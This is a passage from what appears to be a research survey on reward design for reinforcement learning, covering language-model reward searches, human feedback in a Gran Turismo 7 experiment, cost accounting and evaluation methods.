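The cabinet task has so much influence because agents trained on the human reward did so badly on it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, they succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 4% for agents trained on the success signal. Every additional 7 percentage points of success therefore adds 1 to a method's score on this task. A method that always opens the cabinet scores almost 14, while scores on most of the other tasks are between 1 and 2.

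Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat the best earlier method by 25.2% on these tasks, but nearly all of that lead comes from the cabinet task. Without it, Eureka had the highest average. Across all 17 tasks in their experiment, Eureka had the best score on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. On the ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, at 0.71 compared with 0.66 for Eureka and 0.65 for RF-Agent, mainly because of its results on stacking blocks and lifting a pot. R²E still leads RF-Agent when the cabinet task is excluded, but by less.

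None of these experiments strengthened the human baseline. Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues used the benchmarks' original rewards. Liu and colleagues trained their own final agents for 20,000 rounds of learning, but they copied the scores for the human rewards from Gao and colleagues, who had used the benchmarks' default training lengths. Eureka's ant reached a speed of 5.77 in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 12.35 in Liu and colleagues'. The language models also differed, so longer training may not explain all of this gap, but agents with the human reward might also have run faster if they had trained for as long.

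The choice of language model often matters more than the choice of search method. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, Eureka's average rose from 0.63 to 2.00, above the 1.70 that RF-Agent averaged with the smaller model. Liu and colleagues found that, on three tasks, MLREF kept 41% of its performance when they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o. It kept 73% when they instead removed its store of reward terms.

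A stronger model adds little to the total cost. Gao and colleagues report that on the ant task, the language model cost $0.18 for Eureka and $0.32 for RF-Agent, while training the agents took hours on four graphics processors. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) object to training a new policy from scratch for every candidate reward function and propose improving the function and the policy together. Lee and colleagues' system can save time in a similar way by starting each round from the best agent of the previous one. However, an agent that starts with useful skills may succeed with a reward function that could not have taught it those skills, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to reuse the function.

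## Automatic reward search guided by human comments

A person can replace a fitness measure by watching the trained agents and judging them. In this hybrid, a language model writes reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and a person ranks the agents or describes what is wrong with them. The language model then uses this feedback to revise the reward functions.

A written comment affects training differently from a live trainer's feedback. If a TAMER trainer sees a racing car cut a corner and presses "bad", the agent learns to rate that action lower in similar situations. If a person instead writes "it cuts corners", the language model might double the penalty for leaving the track, and the higher penalty then applies throughout the next agent's training. One comment can therefore replace many button presses, provided the language model works out which term of the formula it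 concerns. However, the person has to wait for another agent to train before seeing whether the comment helped.

### Matching GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7

The most detailed test of this approach comes from Ma and colleagues, who tried to match GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing agent, without writing a reward function by hand. (Their first author, Michel Ma, is not the Yecheng Jason Ma who led the work on Eureka.)

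GT Sophy's own reward function has eight terms. It rewards progress along the track and overtaking, and it penalises leaving the course, hitting walls, touching other cars and jerky steering. One of its collision terms depends on an estimate of who was at fault. If GT Sophy was, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities.

The language model received none of this. Its task was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", a description that Ma and colleagues kept vague so as not to hint at a good reward function. It also received a list of the game's variables, which the researchers had taken care to name and annotate clearly. Each round then went as follows:

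1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms. After the first round, it also sees the previous round's best reward function, the values of its terms during training, and the person's comment.
2. A filter keeps the five reward functions with the highest trajectory alignment coefficients, which measure agreement with the preferences collected so far.
3. The program trains one agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the full training time.
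4. GPT-4.1 compares the agents in all ten possible pairs. It describes up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second clips, using video and data from the game, and picks a winner from the descriptions. A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten results into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and comments in words.

The person therefore watches one agent per round instead of five. A search lasts four rounds, so at most three comments can affect a later reward function. The program then trains new agents from scratch on the final reward function for the full training time.

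Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with this system and ten with each of two variants. The first variant used the design of an earlier system, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It wrote one reward function per round and trained one agent with it, and a person commented on each agent. The second variant trained five agents per round but replaced the person's comments with a language model's summary of the best agent's driving.

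To score the finished agents, the researchers started each one in last place in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They measured how long it spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course. An agent counted as finishing last if it went over the limits, which were the worst figures from five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Searches whose agent met the limits | Searches whose agent placed better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leader (metres) |
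|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 |
| Five agents per round, model's summaries | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 |
| GT Sophy | By definition | – | 318 |
| Expert human player | – | – | 549 |

Human comments made good conduct much more reliable. If they made no difference, a gap as large as 10 versus 3 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The gaps between 10 and 8 and between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance. One search without a person still beat GT Sophy, so the language model could sometimes write an excellent racing reward on its own. The distances in the last column make the three search methods look better than they typically were, because each comes from the best of ten searches.

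The experiment used one car on one track, and one author wrote all the comments. The team included Wurman, the first author of the original GT Sophy paper, so the commenter probably knew more than most players about what a racing reward needs. Setting the limits from GT Sophy's own runs favours GT Sophy, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The limits are also a rough measure of sportsmanship, because time spent touching other cars doesn't show who caused the contact. GT Sophy's own reward function was designed to take fault into account. Human experts usually judge the sportsmanship of production agents.

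### A summary is not a criticism

The 3 of 10 result doesn't show that a language model is a poor critic, because Ma and colleagues told the model to summarise the agent's behaviour objectively, without saying whether the behaviour was good or bad. This summary replaced the person's comment. A person could write that the car was pushing others off the road and had to stop, while the model could only report that contact had occurred. A model told to criticise might have done better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also well behind current models.

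The models were allowed only to compare agents, and they did this well. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents from ten of the searches' rounds. The people, who saw only video, agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model's choices matched theirs 74% of the time when it had both video and the game's data, 71% with the data alone, and 63% with video alone. The model therefore depended mainly on exact measurements of position and speed, which may not be available outside a simulator.

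The filter probably contributed little. The coefficient needs about 100 comparisons to be useful in this game, but a search collects only ten per round, so the filter had no comparisons to use in the first round and only 30 in the last. If the full system really is better than the one-agent variant, it is probably because it trained five agents per round and picked the best, which took no extra human time.

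### What the comments had to correct

The generated reward functions mostly contained the right terms. Ma and colleagues examined 200 of them, and all had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. About 91% had a term for smooth driving, and 59% had one for clean overtaking. When the researchers adjusted each function's weights to match the best function found in any search as closely as possible, the average correlation rose to nearly 1. The language model was therefore writing much the same formula each time with different weights. Engineers also spend their time adjusting weights by trial and error.

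Correcting the weights afterwards did not always work. Ma and colleagues tuned the weights of the final reward functions from two poor searches to match the best function, then trained new agents. One improved, but the other had more collisions despite finishing in better positions, even though its reward function now correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Two reward functions can correlate closely over many ordinary moments on the track and still differ on the few that lead to a crash. A person watching the race would notice the crash, which may be why a handful of comments helped so much.

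The system also trained agents in two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in the game: racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. Judging by eye, one search was enough for each. GT Sophy's reward function would not have helped here, and there was no expert reward for comparison, so Ma and colleagues could not tell how close the agents came to the best possible performance.

### People in other reward searches

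Text2Reward and a variant of Eureka use written comments from people, and REvolve uses human rankings. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no person in the search.

| System | Who judged during the search | What they supplied | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | The researchers, acting as ordinary users | Comments after watching a video and seeing a learning curve | Success at stacking cubes rose from 0 to about 100% in two rounds |
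| Eureka with comments | The researchers | Comments in place of the automatic training report | Most of 20 students preferred the result to the ordinary Eureka agent |
| REvolve | Ten evaluators per round | 1,400 video comparisons over seven rounds, with tick-box remarks | New evaluators preferred the result to the automatic version's on all three tasks |
| ROOT | A video model | Critiques of each agent's behaviour | No version with a person to compare |

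**Text2Reward** often needed no comments. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, robots trained with GPT-4's first reward function did about as well as those trained with the benchmark's expert-written one, or better. Xie and colleagues tested comments on a cube-stacking task, where the first attempts did not work reliably. When GPT-4 had seen an example of good reward code from another task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. Without the example, its first reward functions were worse and comments improved them less. Apparently, comments could improve a reasonable draft but were not enough to fix a poor one. Xie and colleagues had only three samples per condition and did not test how much GPT-4 would have improved by trying again without comments.

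In a second example from the same paper, better code would not have removed the need for human feedback, because the instruction was ambiguous. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down but did not say which side should face the floor, and it lay down the wrong way up. One comment resolved the ambiguity.

Eureka can use everyday comments from people in place of its automatic training report. Its developers, Ma and colleagues, tried this on a simulated humanoid learning to run, with one reward function per round. They first complained that the robot ran with a low "duck walk", and next that it hopped on one foot. They then pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for keeping the torso low. Noticing that would require reading the code, so an ordinary viewer could not have given all of the feedback.

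The final robot ran a little more slowly than the one from the ordinary search but looked steadier, and a large majority of the students preferred it. The ordinary search optimised only for speed, so the students' preference shows that speed was an incomplete measure of good running. It is weaker evidence on whether a person is a better critic than a program.

The Eureka paper also tested starting the search from a human-written reward function. On every two-handed task selected for this test, the result was better than both the human reward and ordinary Eureka, even where the human reward was poor. The paper suggests that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

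**REvolve** turns people's choices into scores with the Elo system used for chess players. Every agent starts at 1,500 points. If agents A and B have scores σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. After each comparison, A's score changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and expected result, so a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points. GPT-4 then changes one term of a high-scoring reward function or combines terms from two of them, guided by the evaluators' remarks about what was good or needed work.

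Hazra and Sygkounas compared this with an automatic version that used a hand-written fitness measure and training statistics. The tasks were driving in a simulated neighbourhood, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. In the final ratings, the human-guided agents scored 46, 72 and 70 points higher, so by the formula they would win about 57%, 60% and 60% of comparisons against the automatic version's agents. The researchers also added human feedback to Eureka, where the implied win rates over automatic feedback were between 61% and 67%.

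Those are moderate gains for 1,400 judgements, and they come from only two runs per method. The human-guided agents also did better on the hand-written fitness measure, although the automatic searches optimised that measure directly and the people did not. For two of the tasks, the measure gave little guidance beyond the final speed or the time taken to open the door. The people's remarks evidently helped GPT-4 find improvements that the statistics did not suggest. Because the automatic version replaced both the rankings and the remarks, the experiment can't show which helped more.

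The expert-written rewards came last on all three tasks. For driving, the researchers tried 17 sets of weights for the expert's formula, while each REvolve search trained agents on 112 reward functions.

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) also ask people to choose between videos, but they put the choices directly into the language model's prompt to guide the next reward functions. In tests with simulated choices, ICPL needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward model from scratch, because the language model already contains some information about the task. It also worked in trials with real people.

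### A search with no person in it

ROOT replaces the human commenter with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watches each trained agent and describes how its behaviour falls short of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposes a change to the reward function, criticises its own proposal in a separate role, and writes the new code. The system keeps every reward function, critique and result in a tree, so it can return to an earlier version when a change makes the results worse.

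Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven movement tasks with four simulated robots. Human raters compared its agents with those of other automatic systems on three of the tasks: a crab-like sideways crawl, a spider-like creep and a canter. They preferred ROOT's agents in 51% to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The low end of that range is close to an even split, and the paper does not report the number of raters.

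Removing parts of the system had a much larger effect. On the same three tasks, agents moved their legs in the right pattern 51% of the time on average with the full system. This fell to 11% when the language model could not consult earlier experiments, and to 2% when the video critiques were also removed. Critiques from a model are therefore useful, at least when the system cannot consult earlier experiments. No person commented in any version, so it is unknown whether these critiques are as useful as a person's comments.

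### Do these searches still need a person?

The evidence that human comments improve the search comes mainly from Gran Turismo, where removing the person cut the number of well-behaved agents from ten to three. REvolve's results also support this, though less strongly. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model revised rewards in a loop and produced agents competitive with those trained on a human expert's rewards, but the expert's rewards led to higher peak performance.

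However, none of these experiments compared a person with an AI system doing the same job. The Gran Turismo searches without a person used neutral summaries, REvolve's automatic version used training statistics, and ROOT had no human version. The gains were therefore measured against weak substitutes for a person. They show that a search needs someone or something to judge the behaviour, but not that it has to be a person.

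People now do much less of the work. REvolve used 1,400 human comparisons. In Gran Turismo, a model made the comparisons almost as well as people did, and one person contributed a few comments per search. ROOT needs no human input after the task description, but its descriptions are much more exact than the request for "good sportsmanship". For a trot, the description specifies which diagonal pairs of legs should move together and that the pairs should alternate, which somebody had to know and write down. Where the description leaves something open, as with the robot that lay down the wrong way up, a person eventually has to supply the missing information, and many people find that easier after seeing a wrong result.

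Relying only on models to judge the agents' behavior is also risky. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three other video models rate the finished agents from 1 to 5. The models gave one rival system's trotting robot 3.94 and its pacing robot 4.17, although the robots' accuracy scores, based on measurements of movement such as speed and foot contacts, were 0% and 7%. A search that relied on such ratings could stop with a convincing-looking robot that moves incorrectly.

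On present evidence, the person's role is shrinking to occasional correction. A few human comments per search seem worthwhile when the request is vague or the important faults are hard to measure. The case for them is much weaker when the request is exact and a good numerical check exists.

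## How the comparisons are scored and what each method costs

Commenting on a few racing agents takes a person minutes, but the accompanying search trains twenty agents, which takes days of computing. How efficient the method seems therefore depends on whether one counts human time or computing time, and most comparisons of reward methods count only one.

### Which budget each study fixed

In Tetris, agents with live trainers led after three games and were far behind after 3,000, so which method wins can depend on how many games are allowed. It can also depend on whether training is measured in games or in time, because an agent with a live trainer has to run slowly enough for a person to follow, unlike one with a coded reward. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) report in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* that most agents finished 100,000 training games of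 pursuit on a 20-by-20 grid within a few seconds on an ordinary PC. Counting games makes sense for a physical robot, where every attempt takes real time and may break something. In a fast simulation, it understates how much time live training takes compared with a coded reward.

| Comparison | What the researchers held equal | What the comparison left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback added to Sarsa, Mountain Car | 500 episodes | The trainers' time, and practice runs to choose the weights |
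| Deep TAMER, Bowling | 15 minutes of training | Pretraining on recorded frames, and 10 minutes of practice for each trainer |
| Pref-GUIDE, mazes | 60 minutes of training per agent | The attention of the other 49 trainers |
| Human and synthetic comparisons, robots and Atari | Number of comparisons | Engineers' work on the coded reward |
| Eureka and human-written rewards | Learning algorithm and its settings | The agents trained during the search, and the hours behind the human rewards |
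| Gran Turismo | Four rounds per search, and 1,500 epochs for each final agent | Different amounts of computing per search, and the work on GT Sophy's reward |

Some of these budgets can be compared by converting them to time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips, so 700 comparisons for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game take four and a half to eight hours. The Atari comparisons take much longer than Deep TAMER's 15 minutes, although several people can share the work.

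*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilt six published automatic methods in one shared program and gave them equal computing budgets on four groups of simulated robot tasks. The budget counts the training steps for every candidate in a search, so five rounds of ten candidates at a million steps each use 50 million steps. REvolve, in its version without human judges, came first in three groups and second to Lee and colleagues' video-judged system in the other. None of the remaining methods consistently beat another. The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices, such as how much history to show the language model, and only four clearly helped.

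These results give reason to doubt some of the reported leads of newer search methods over Eureka, since differences in code and computing may account for part of them. Giving each method the same number of training steps still doesn't equalize the total resources used, because that budget excludes running the language and video models and the work of developing a method. The researchers tried 24 configurations in developing their two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. Most configurations used 24 to 30 trained agents per search, so even one search per configuration would have meant training roughly 600 agents.

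### Fifty trainers and forty days

Pooled voting gave the best results in Ji and Chen's maze tests. It used ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, or 500 minutes in total, compared with 10 for a single trainer. Their graphs measure minutes of agent training, so they don't show the extra 490 minutes of human attention. Training one maze agent this way takes all 500 minutes, but reusing the pooled reward model for fifty agents brings the average down to ten minutes each. Nobody has tested what one person could achieve by giving feedback for 500 minutes.

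For Gran Turismo, the main resource needed is computing time. A full search by Ma and colleagues trained five agents for 300 epochs in each of four rounds, or 6,000 epochs in total. A full training run of 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on GT Sophy's hardware, so the search would take about 40 days if the agents were trained one at a time. Training all five agents in a round at once would cut this to about eight days but would need five times as many machines. Training the final agent adds another ten days.

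Whether the full system or the variant that trained one agent per round does better for the same amount of computing depends on which epochs are counted. The one-agent variant used only 1,200 epochs per search, and one in ten of its searches beat GT Sophy, compared with three in ten for the full system. If those rates are right, five one-agent searches would have a 41% chance of beating GT Sophy at least once, while one full search, which uses the same number of search epochs, would have a 30% chance. But each search also has to train a final agent, which brings the total to 7,500 epochs for a full search and 2,700 for a one-agent search. The epochs used by one full search are then enough for fewer than three one-agent searches, which would have at most a 27% chance. Ten searches per method are too few for these percentages to be reliable, and repeated searches would also need more human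 comments.

### Scoring agents without a coded metric

In 2010 Knox and Stone restricted their tests to tasks with a performance metric. Such a metric can often also serve as a coded reward, so researchers mostly test interactive shaping where a live trainer is least needed. Knox and Stone also expected shaping to help where no metric exists, for example when someone trains a service robot.

It is hard to say whether testing on tasks with a simple metric favours coded rewards or human trainers. An agent with a coded reward can train on the exact quantity that decides its score, which is an advantage over an agent trained by a person with two buttons. But tasks with a simple metric usually have goals that a trainer can easily recognise, so trainers may do worse on the vaguer tasks for which people would want them.

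People can rate finished agents without a metric, but some faults don't show on video. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how fully each agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots assist patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where humanoids walk, crawl and handle objects.

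The low correlations could come from poor ratings or poor scores, and the researchers found problems with both. On HumanoidBench, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards for "walking" and "crawling". On Assistax, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of 300 kilograms), a force that viewers can't judge from a recording.

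The two raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether the agent moved as they would expect (0.54). Both had helped develop methods in the comparison, which could have biased their ratings. Outside raters who don't know which method produced which agent would remove that source of bias.

Ma and colleagues used blind human comparisons of racing agents to check their AI judge, not to score the finished agents. People agreed with each other 79% of the time. If the disagreements came from independent mistakes that everyone was equally likely to make, about one label in eight would be wrong, so a small panel could not distinguish two agents of similar quality. A preference test also doesn't show whether both agents are bad, and results from panels that saw different agents are hard to compare.

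When a task has no known correct reward, researchers can also score a reward design by counting forbidden behaviours. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks of this kind, and the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Such counts are easy to check, but somebody has to choose the criteria, and a car can meet them all and still drive in a way its passengers dislike.

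### Baselines and stopping points

Knox and Stone took unusual care with the baseline in their Mountain Car experiments on combining feedback with Sarsa. They tuned six of Sarsa's settings for the highest total reward over 500 episodes, until further changes brought no noticeable gain, and did not retune them for the combined methods. They ran each method at least 30 times. In a longer check, they trained Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes, with only ten runs for each of two sets of settings. These experiments are good evidence about Sarsa, but Knox and Stone noted that more effective algorithms exist for Mountain Car.

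Other comparisons stop before the automatic method has had much time. The algorithms compared with Deep TAMER had 15 minutes of training, although researchers often train such algorithms for days. Ji and Chen stopped after 20 minutes in Bowling and 60 in the mazes. These tests show which method is ahead at that point, and the lead could change later. Short training can also affect which rewards a search selects. Ma and colleagues judged candidate rewards after 300 epochs, when the agents had probably not finished learning, so the search may have favoured rewards that agents learn from quickly over rewards that eventually produce better drivers.

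Reward functions described as "expert" can differ greatly in how much work went into them. GT Sophy's developers improved theirs over time for a commercial game, so beating it is much more impressive than beating a benchmark's default reward function.

The number of runs also varies widely. Christiano and colleagues did one run per task with human comparisons, REvolve used two per method, and Ma and colleagues did ten searches per method. Human feedback is expensive to repeat, so experiments with people tend to have the fewest runs.

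### Timing the people who design rewards

Few studies have measured how much time and effort reward design takes. In 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had explicitly considered designers' effort and expertise. They asked 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers to speed up learning with several methods. In the two experiments with students, each student had at most 45 minutes per method and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

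Sixteen students wrote reward-shaping functions for the pursuit game, and 15 produced an agent that beat the one without shaping. Most had rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. With shaping, the predators needed an average of 45 steps to catch the prey during training, compared with 144 without it. On a version of Super Mario Bros, 11 of another 16 students failed to improve on the unshaped agent. Rewarding Mario for moving right is not enough, because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Each test also took up to half a minute, so the students spent a few of their 45 minutes waiting for results.

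The programmers had no time limit and kept their own records. Reward shaping took about 30 minutes for a simple football game, 3 hours for the pursuit game and 2 hours for Mario. More time did not necessarily help. The Mario programmer's best function was the first or second one tried, and the pursuit programmer's was the first of about a dozen. These times are only a rough guide because each task had just one programmer.

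In their 2025 study of choosing between ready-made rewards, Muslimani and colleagues measured time and workload. Practitioners took about half as long on average with the trajectory alignment coefficient, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that these times exclude the work of ranking the runs, which the coefficient requires. In the Lunar Lander study, they found that workload was 30% lower with the coefficient. They did not include language-model tools such as Eureka because training an agent for every candidate would have taken too long for an interactive session.

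*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also timed people, both when they designed a separate reward for each environment and when they designed a single reward for all of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the NASA questionnaire to weigh the workload of human involvement against the agents' performance. None of these studies timed an engineer, a live trainer and a language-model search on the same task. Bahrpeyma's survey compares the overhead of different methods, but it lists interactive shaping as "human cost" and rewards from language and vision models as "very high". The survey calls these assessments qualitative, so they can't be converted into hours or money.

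### What a decisive comparison would need

A comparison that could settle which source of reward is best for a given task would hold these things fixed:

- **The learner.** Every method would use the same learning algorithm where possible, with the same allowance for tuning. Bahrpeyma also recommends comparable tuning budgets.
- **Human time.** The total would include trainers, judges, engineers, practice sessions, and whoever wrote the instructions or the fitness measure.
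- **Computing.** The total would include discarded candidates, pretraining and the final agent, as well as the use of language and video models.

It would also report:

- results at several budgets, continuing until each method stops improving;
- the average and spread over all runs, as well as the best one;
- the experience and workload of the people involved;
- blind ratings by people who trained none of the agents, together with measurements of things they can't see, such as force.

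## Where the methods have been tested, and on whom

An experiment can show that an algorithm works with ideal feedback, that ordinary people can train agents with it, or that it carries over to a new kind of task, and each claim needs different evidence. If a program labels Pac-Man's moves without error, the results show how well the algorithm works with perfect feedback, but not how it would cope with late or careless labels. Having fifty people train agents in a maze would test whether ordinary people can use the method for that task, but not whether they could use it to train a robot.

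### Twenty-four experiments

The table below lists the main experiments from earlier sections in which a person or a simulated trainer gave feedback on an agent's behaviour. It leaves out language models, brain signals, reward functions written entirely by hand, and automatic searches that ran without a trainer. It also includes three experiments not discussed earlier. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways for students to advise an agent. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV control with Policy and Reward Shaping* (Millán-Arias, Contreras and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated drone. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used TAMER on a physical robot called Nexi. The table does not cover all of the literature, so its proportions are only a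 rough guide to the field.

The last column shows whether the researchers also used a coded reward or an automatic search in the same experiment, either for comparison or in combination with the feedback.

| Domain | Task | Study | Method | Who gave the feedback | Other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text world | Socialising in LambdaMOO | Isbell and colleagues | Feedback as reward | 254 users | None |
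| Grid | Crossing 30 squares | Knox and Stone | Predicted approval | 107 people in the larger of two tests | None |
| Grid | Avoiding a row of squares | MacGlashan and colleagues | COACH and TAMER | Simulated trainer | Coded |
| Grid, simulated control | Reaching a goal, balancing a pole | Behboudian and colleagues | PIES | Simulated trainer | Coded |
| Video game | Virtual kitchen | Thomaz and Breazeal | Feedback as reward, with guidance | Non-experts | Coded |
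| Video game | Tetris | Knox and Stone | TAMER | 9 people, 4 from outside computer science | Published results only |
| Video game | Pac-Man, Frogger | Griffith and colleagues | Advise | Simulated trainer | Coded |
| Video game | Pac-Man | Cederborg and colleagues | Advise | 26 volunteers | Coded |
| Video game, simulated control | Pac-Man, balancing a pole | Yu, Yang and colleagues | Switching between methods | Simulated trainer and people | Coded |
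| Video game | Super Mario | Harutyunyan and colleagues | Praise as a learned potential | Volunteers | Coded |
| Video game | Minecraft navigation | Arumugam and colleagues | Deep COACH and Deep TAMER | 2 researchers | None |
| Video game | Bowling | Warnell and colleagues | Deep TAMER and TAMER | 18 people | Coded |
| Video game | Bowling, two mazes | *GUIDE* | Feedback added to the reward | 50 adults | Coded |
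| Video game, simulated robots | Atari, eight robot tasks | Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of clips | Contractors and 1 researcher | Coded |
| Video game | Gran Turismo 7 | Ma and colleagues | Comments on an automatic search | 1 author | Coded and automatic |
| Simulated control | Mountain Car | Knox and Stone | TAMER | 19 people, 4 from outside computer science | Coded |
| Simulated control | Mountain Car, balancing a pole | Knox and Stone | TAMER combined with Sarsa | 2 earlier trainers, 1 researcher | Coded |
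| Simulated control | Mountain Car | Bignold and colleagues | Judgements or suggested moves | 20 students | Coded |
| Simulated robot | Stacking cubes | Xie and colleagues | Comments on an automatic search | The researchers | Coded |
| Simulated robot | Running humanoid | Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | Comments on an automatic search | The researchers | Automatic |
| Simulated driving and robots | Driving, running, opening a door | Hazra and Sygkounas | Comparisons guiding a search | 10 people per round | Coded and automatic |
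| Simulated flight | Flying out of a room | Millán-Arias and colleagues | Suggested moves, replaced rewards | A trained agent | Coded |
| Physical robot | TurtleBot | MacGlashan and colleagues | COACH and TAMER | 1 co-author | None |
| Physical robot | Nexi | Knox and colleagues | TAMER | A human trainer | None |

Twenty-two of the 24 experiments took place entirely on a computer. In most, a person could watch the agent on a screen and tell within seconds or minutes whether it did well. The main exception is Cobot, which interacted with its users for five months. Seventeen experiments included a coded reward, but neither of the two with physical robots did, so the experiments can't show whether a physical robot learns better or faster from a live trainer than from a coded reward.

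None of the experiments compared live training with an automatic reward search. In the four that involved an automatic search, people guided the search rather than training an agent directly. Live trainers have mostly taught agents in grids, video games and small control problems, while language models have mostly written rewards for simulated robots. Pole balancing comes closest to a shared task, but the results are not comparable because Knox and Stone's agents earned a point for each step the pole stayed up, while Cardenoso and Caarls measured the error in its angle.

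Arzate Cruz and Igarashi reviewed work from 2010 to 2019 in robotics, game AI and human-computer interaction, and their table of selected studies shows a similar pattern. Of its 22 rows, four include Pac-Man, another four a grid world, and four a physical robot. Several of the table's experiments also appear in the table above, so the evidence is only partly independent. For human-computer interaction, the field that studies users most closely, they list only grid worlds and a small version of Pac-Man.

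Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey classifies four interactive methods (TAMER, Advise, COACH and Deep TAMER), all from 2018 or earlier. The survey covers representative methods and does not count publications, so these dates don't prove that work on live training has slowed. GUIDE, for example, is a more recent live-training method.

### What simulated trainers leave out

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and experimenters rerun the test each time they change a setting. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) add that reusing the same people biases the results, because they learn how the agent behaves. A simulated trainer can repeat the same training hundreds of times without introducing this bias, because it doesn't learn between runs.

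Experimenters usually build a simulated trainer from a policy that already performs well, often one trained on the task's coded reward. At each step, the program compares the learner's action with the one this policy would choose and outputs "right" or "wrong". The experimenter can set it to skip feedback on some steps or give the wrong label at a set rate. This design needs a reliable source of correct answers, so it works best on tasks that already have a good coded reward.

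Bignold and colleagues describe three kinds of model for a simulated trainer. A heuristic model follows fixed rules, a probabilistic model takes each action as often as real users did, and a stochastic model varies randomly over time. They recommend that any simulated trainer be able to do everything a real user might do and nothing a real user wouldn't, and that it sometimes behave unusually instead of always acting like the average user. A trainer that labels every step correctly fails the last of these recommendations.

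They also list seven traits of human advice that an experimenter might want to reproduce. The examples in the last column come from the experiments already described.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the advice fits the situation | Trainers sometimes approve of bad moves |
| Availability | Whether the trainer responds in time, or at all | Pac-Man volunteers left about 30% of moves unlabelled |
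| Latency | How long the advice takes to arrive | Bowling trainers typically responded 2 to 4 seconds after the action they were judging |
| Reward bias | A preference for praise or for blame | 45 of 46 Tetris and Mountain Car trainers gave more praise than blame |
| Concept drift | A change over time in what the trainer wants or understands | A trainer may praise exploring a maze at first, then expect the agent to head for the target |
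| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions, and a tendency to advise only on familiar parts of the task | A Tetris trainer can't teach a clever move that they have never considered |
| Knowledge level | How broad and deep the trainer's knowledge is | Pac-Man volunteers accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher knew one |

Griffith and colleagues varied only accuracy and availability when they tested Advise. Fatigue can affect several of the listed traits, though it is not listed separately. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less feedback as training goes on, and that less of it is positive. They also report that less keen users take longer to decide, so no single assumed delay will suit every trainer.

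Leaving out latency matters because mistakes caused by a delay may not cancel out over many labels, as random mistakes tend to. Suppose Advise is set to treat its trainer as right 80% of the time, but late button presses keep being credited to the wrong action. If a correct move collects three more disapprovals than approvals as a result, Advise's formula gives it a probability of 0.008/(0.008 + 0.512), or about 1.5%, of being right. Further feedback with the same delay lowers that probability even more.

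#### Five voices and no human judgement

In the drone experiment, Millán-Arias and colleagues combined a simulated trainer with recorded human speech. A simulated drone had to find its way out of a room ten metres square, which was empty in one version and contained 11 pillars in another. The trainer was an agent that had already learned the task from the coded reward. On 15% of steps, it replaced either the learner's action or its reward. It gave this advice by playing recorded commands from five people, in Spanish or English, which a speech recogniser converted to text. The setup therefore included speech-recognition errors but no errors of human judgement.

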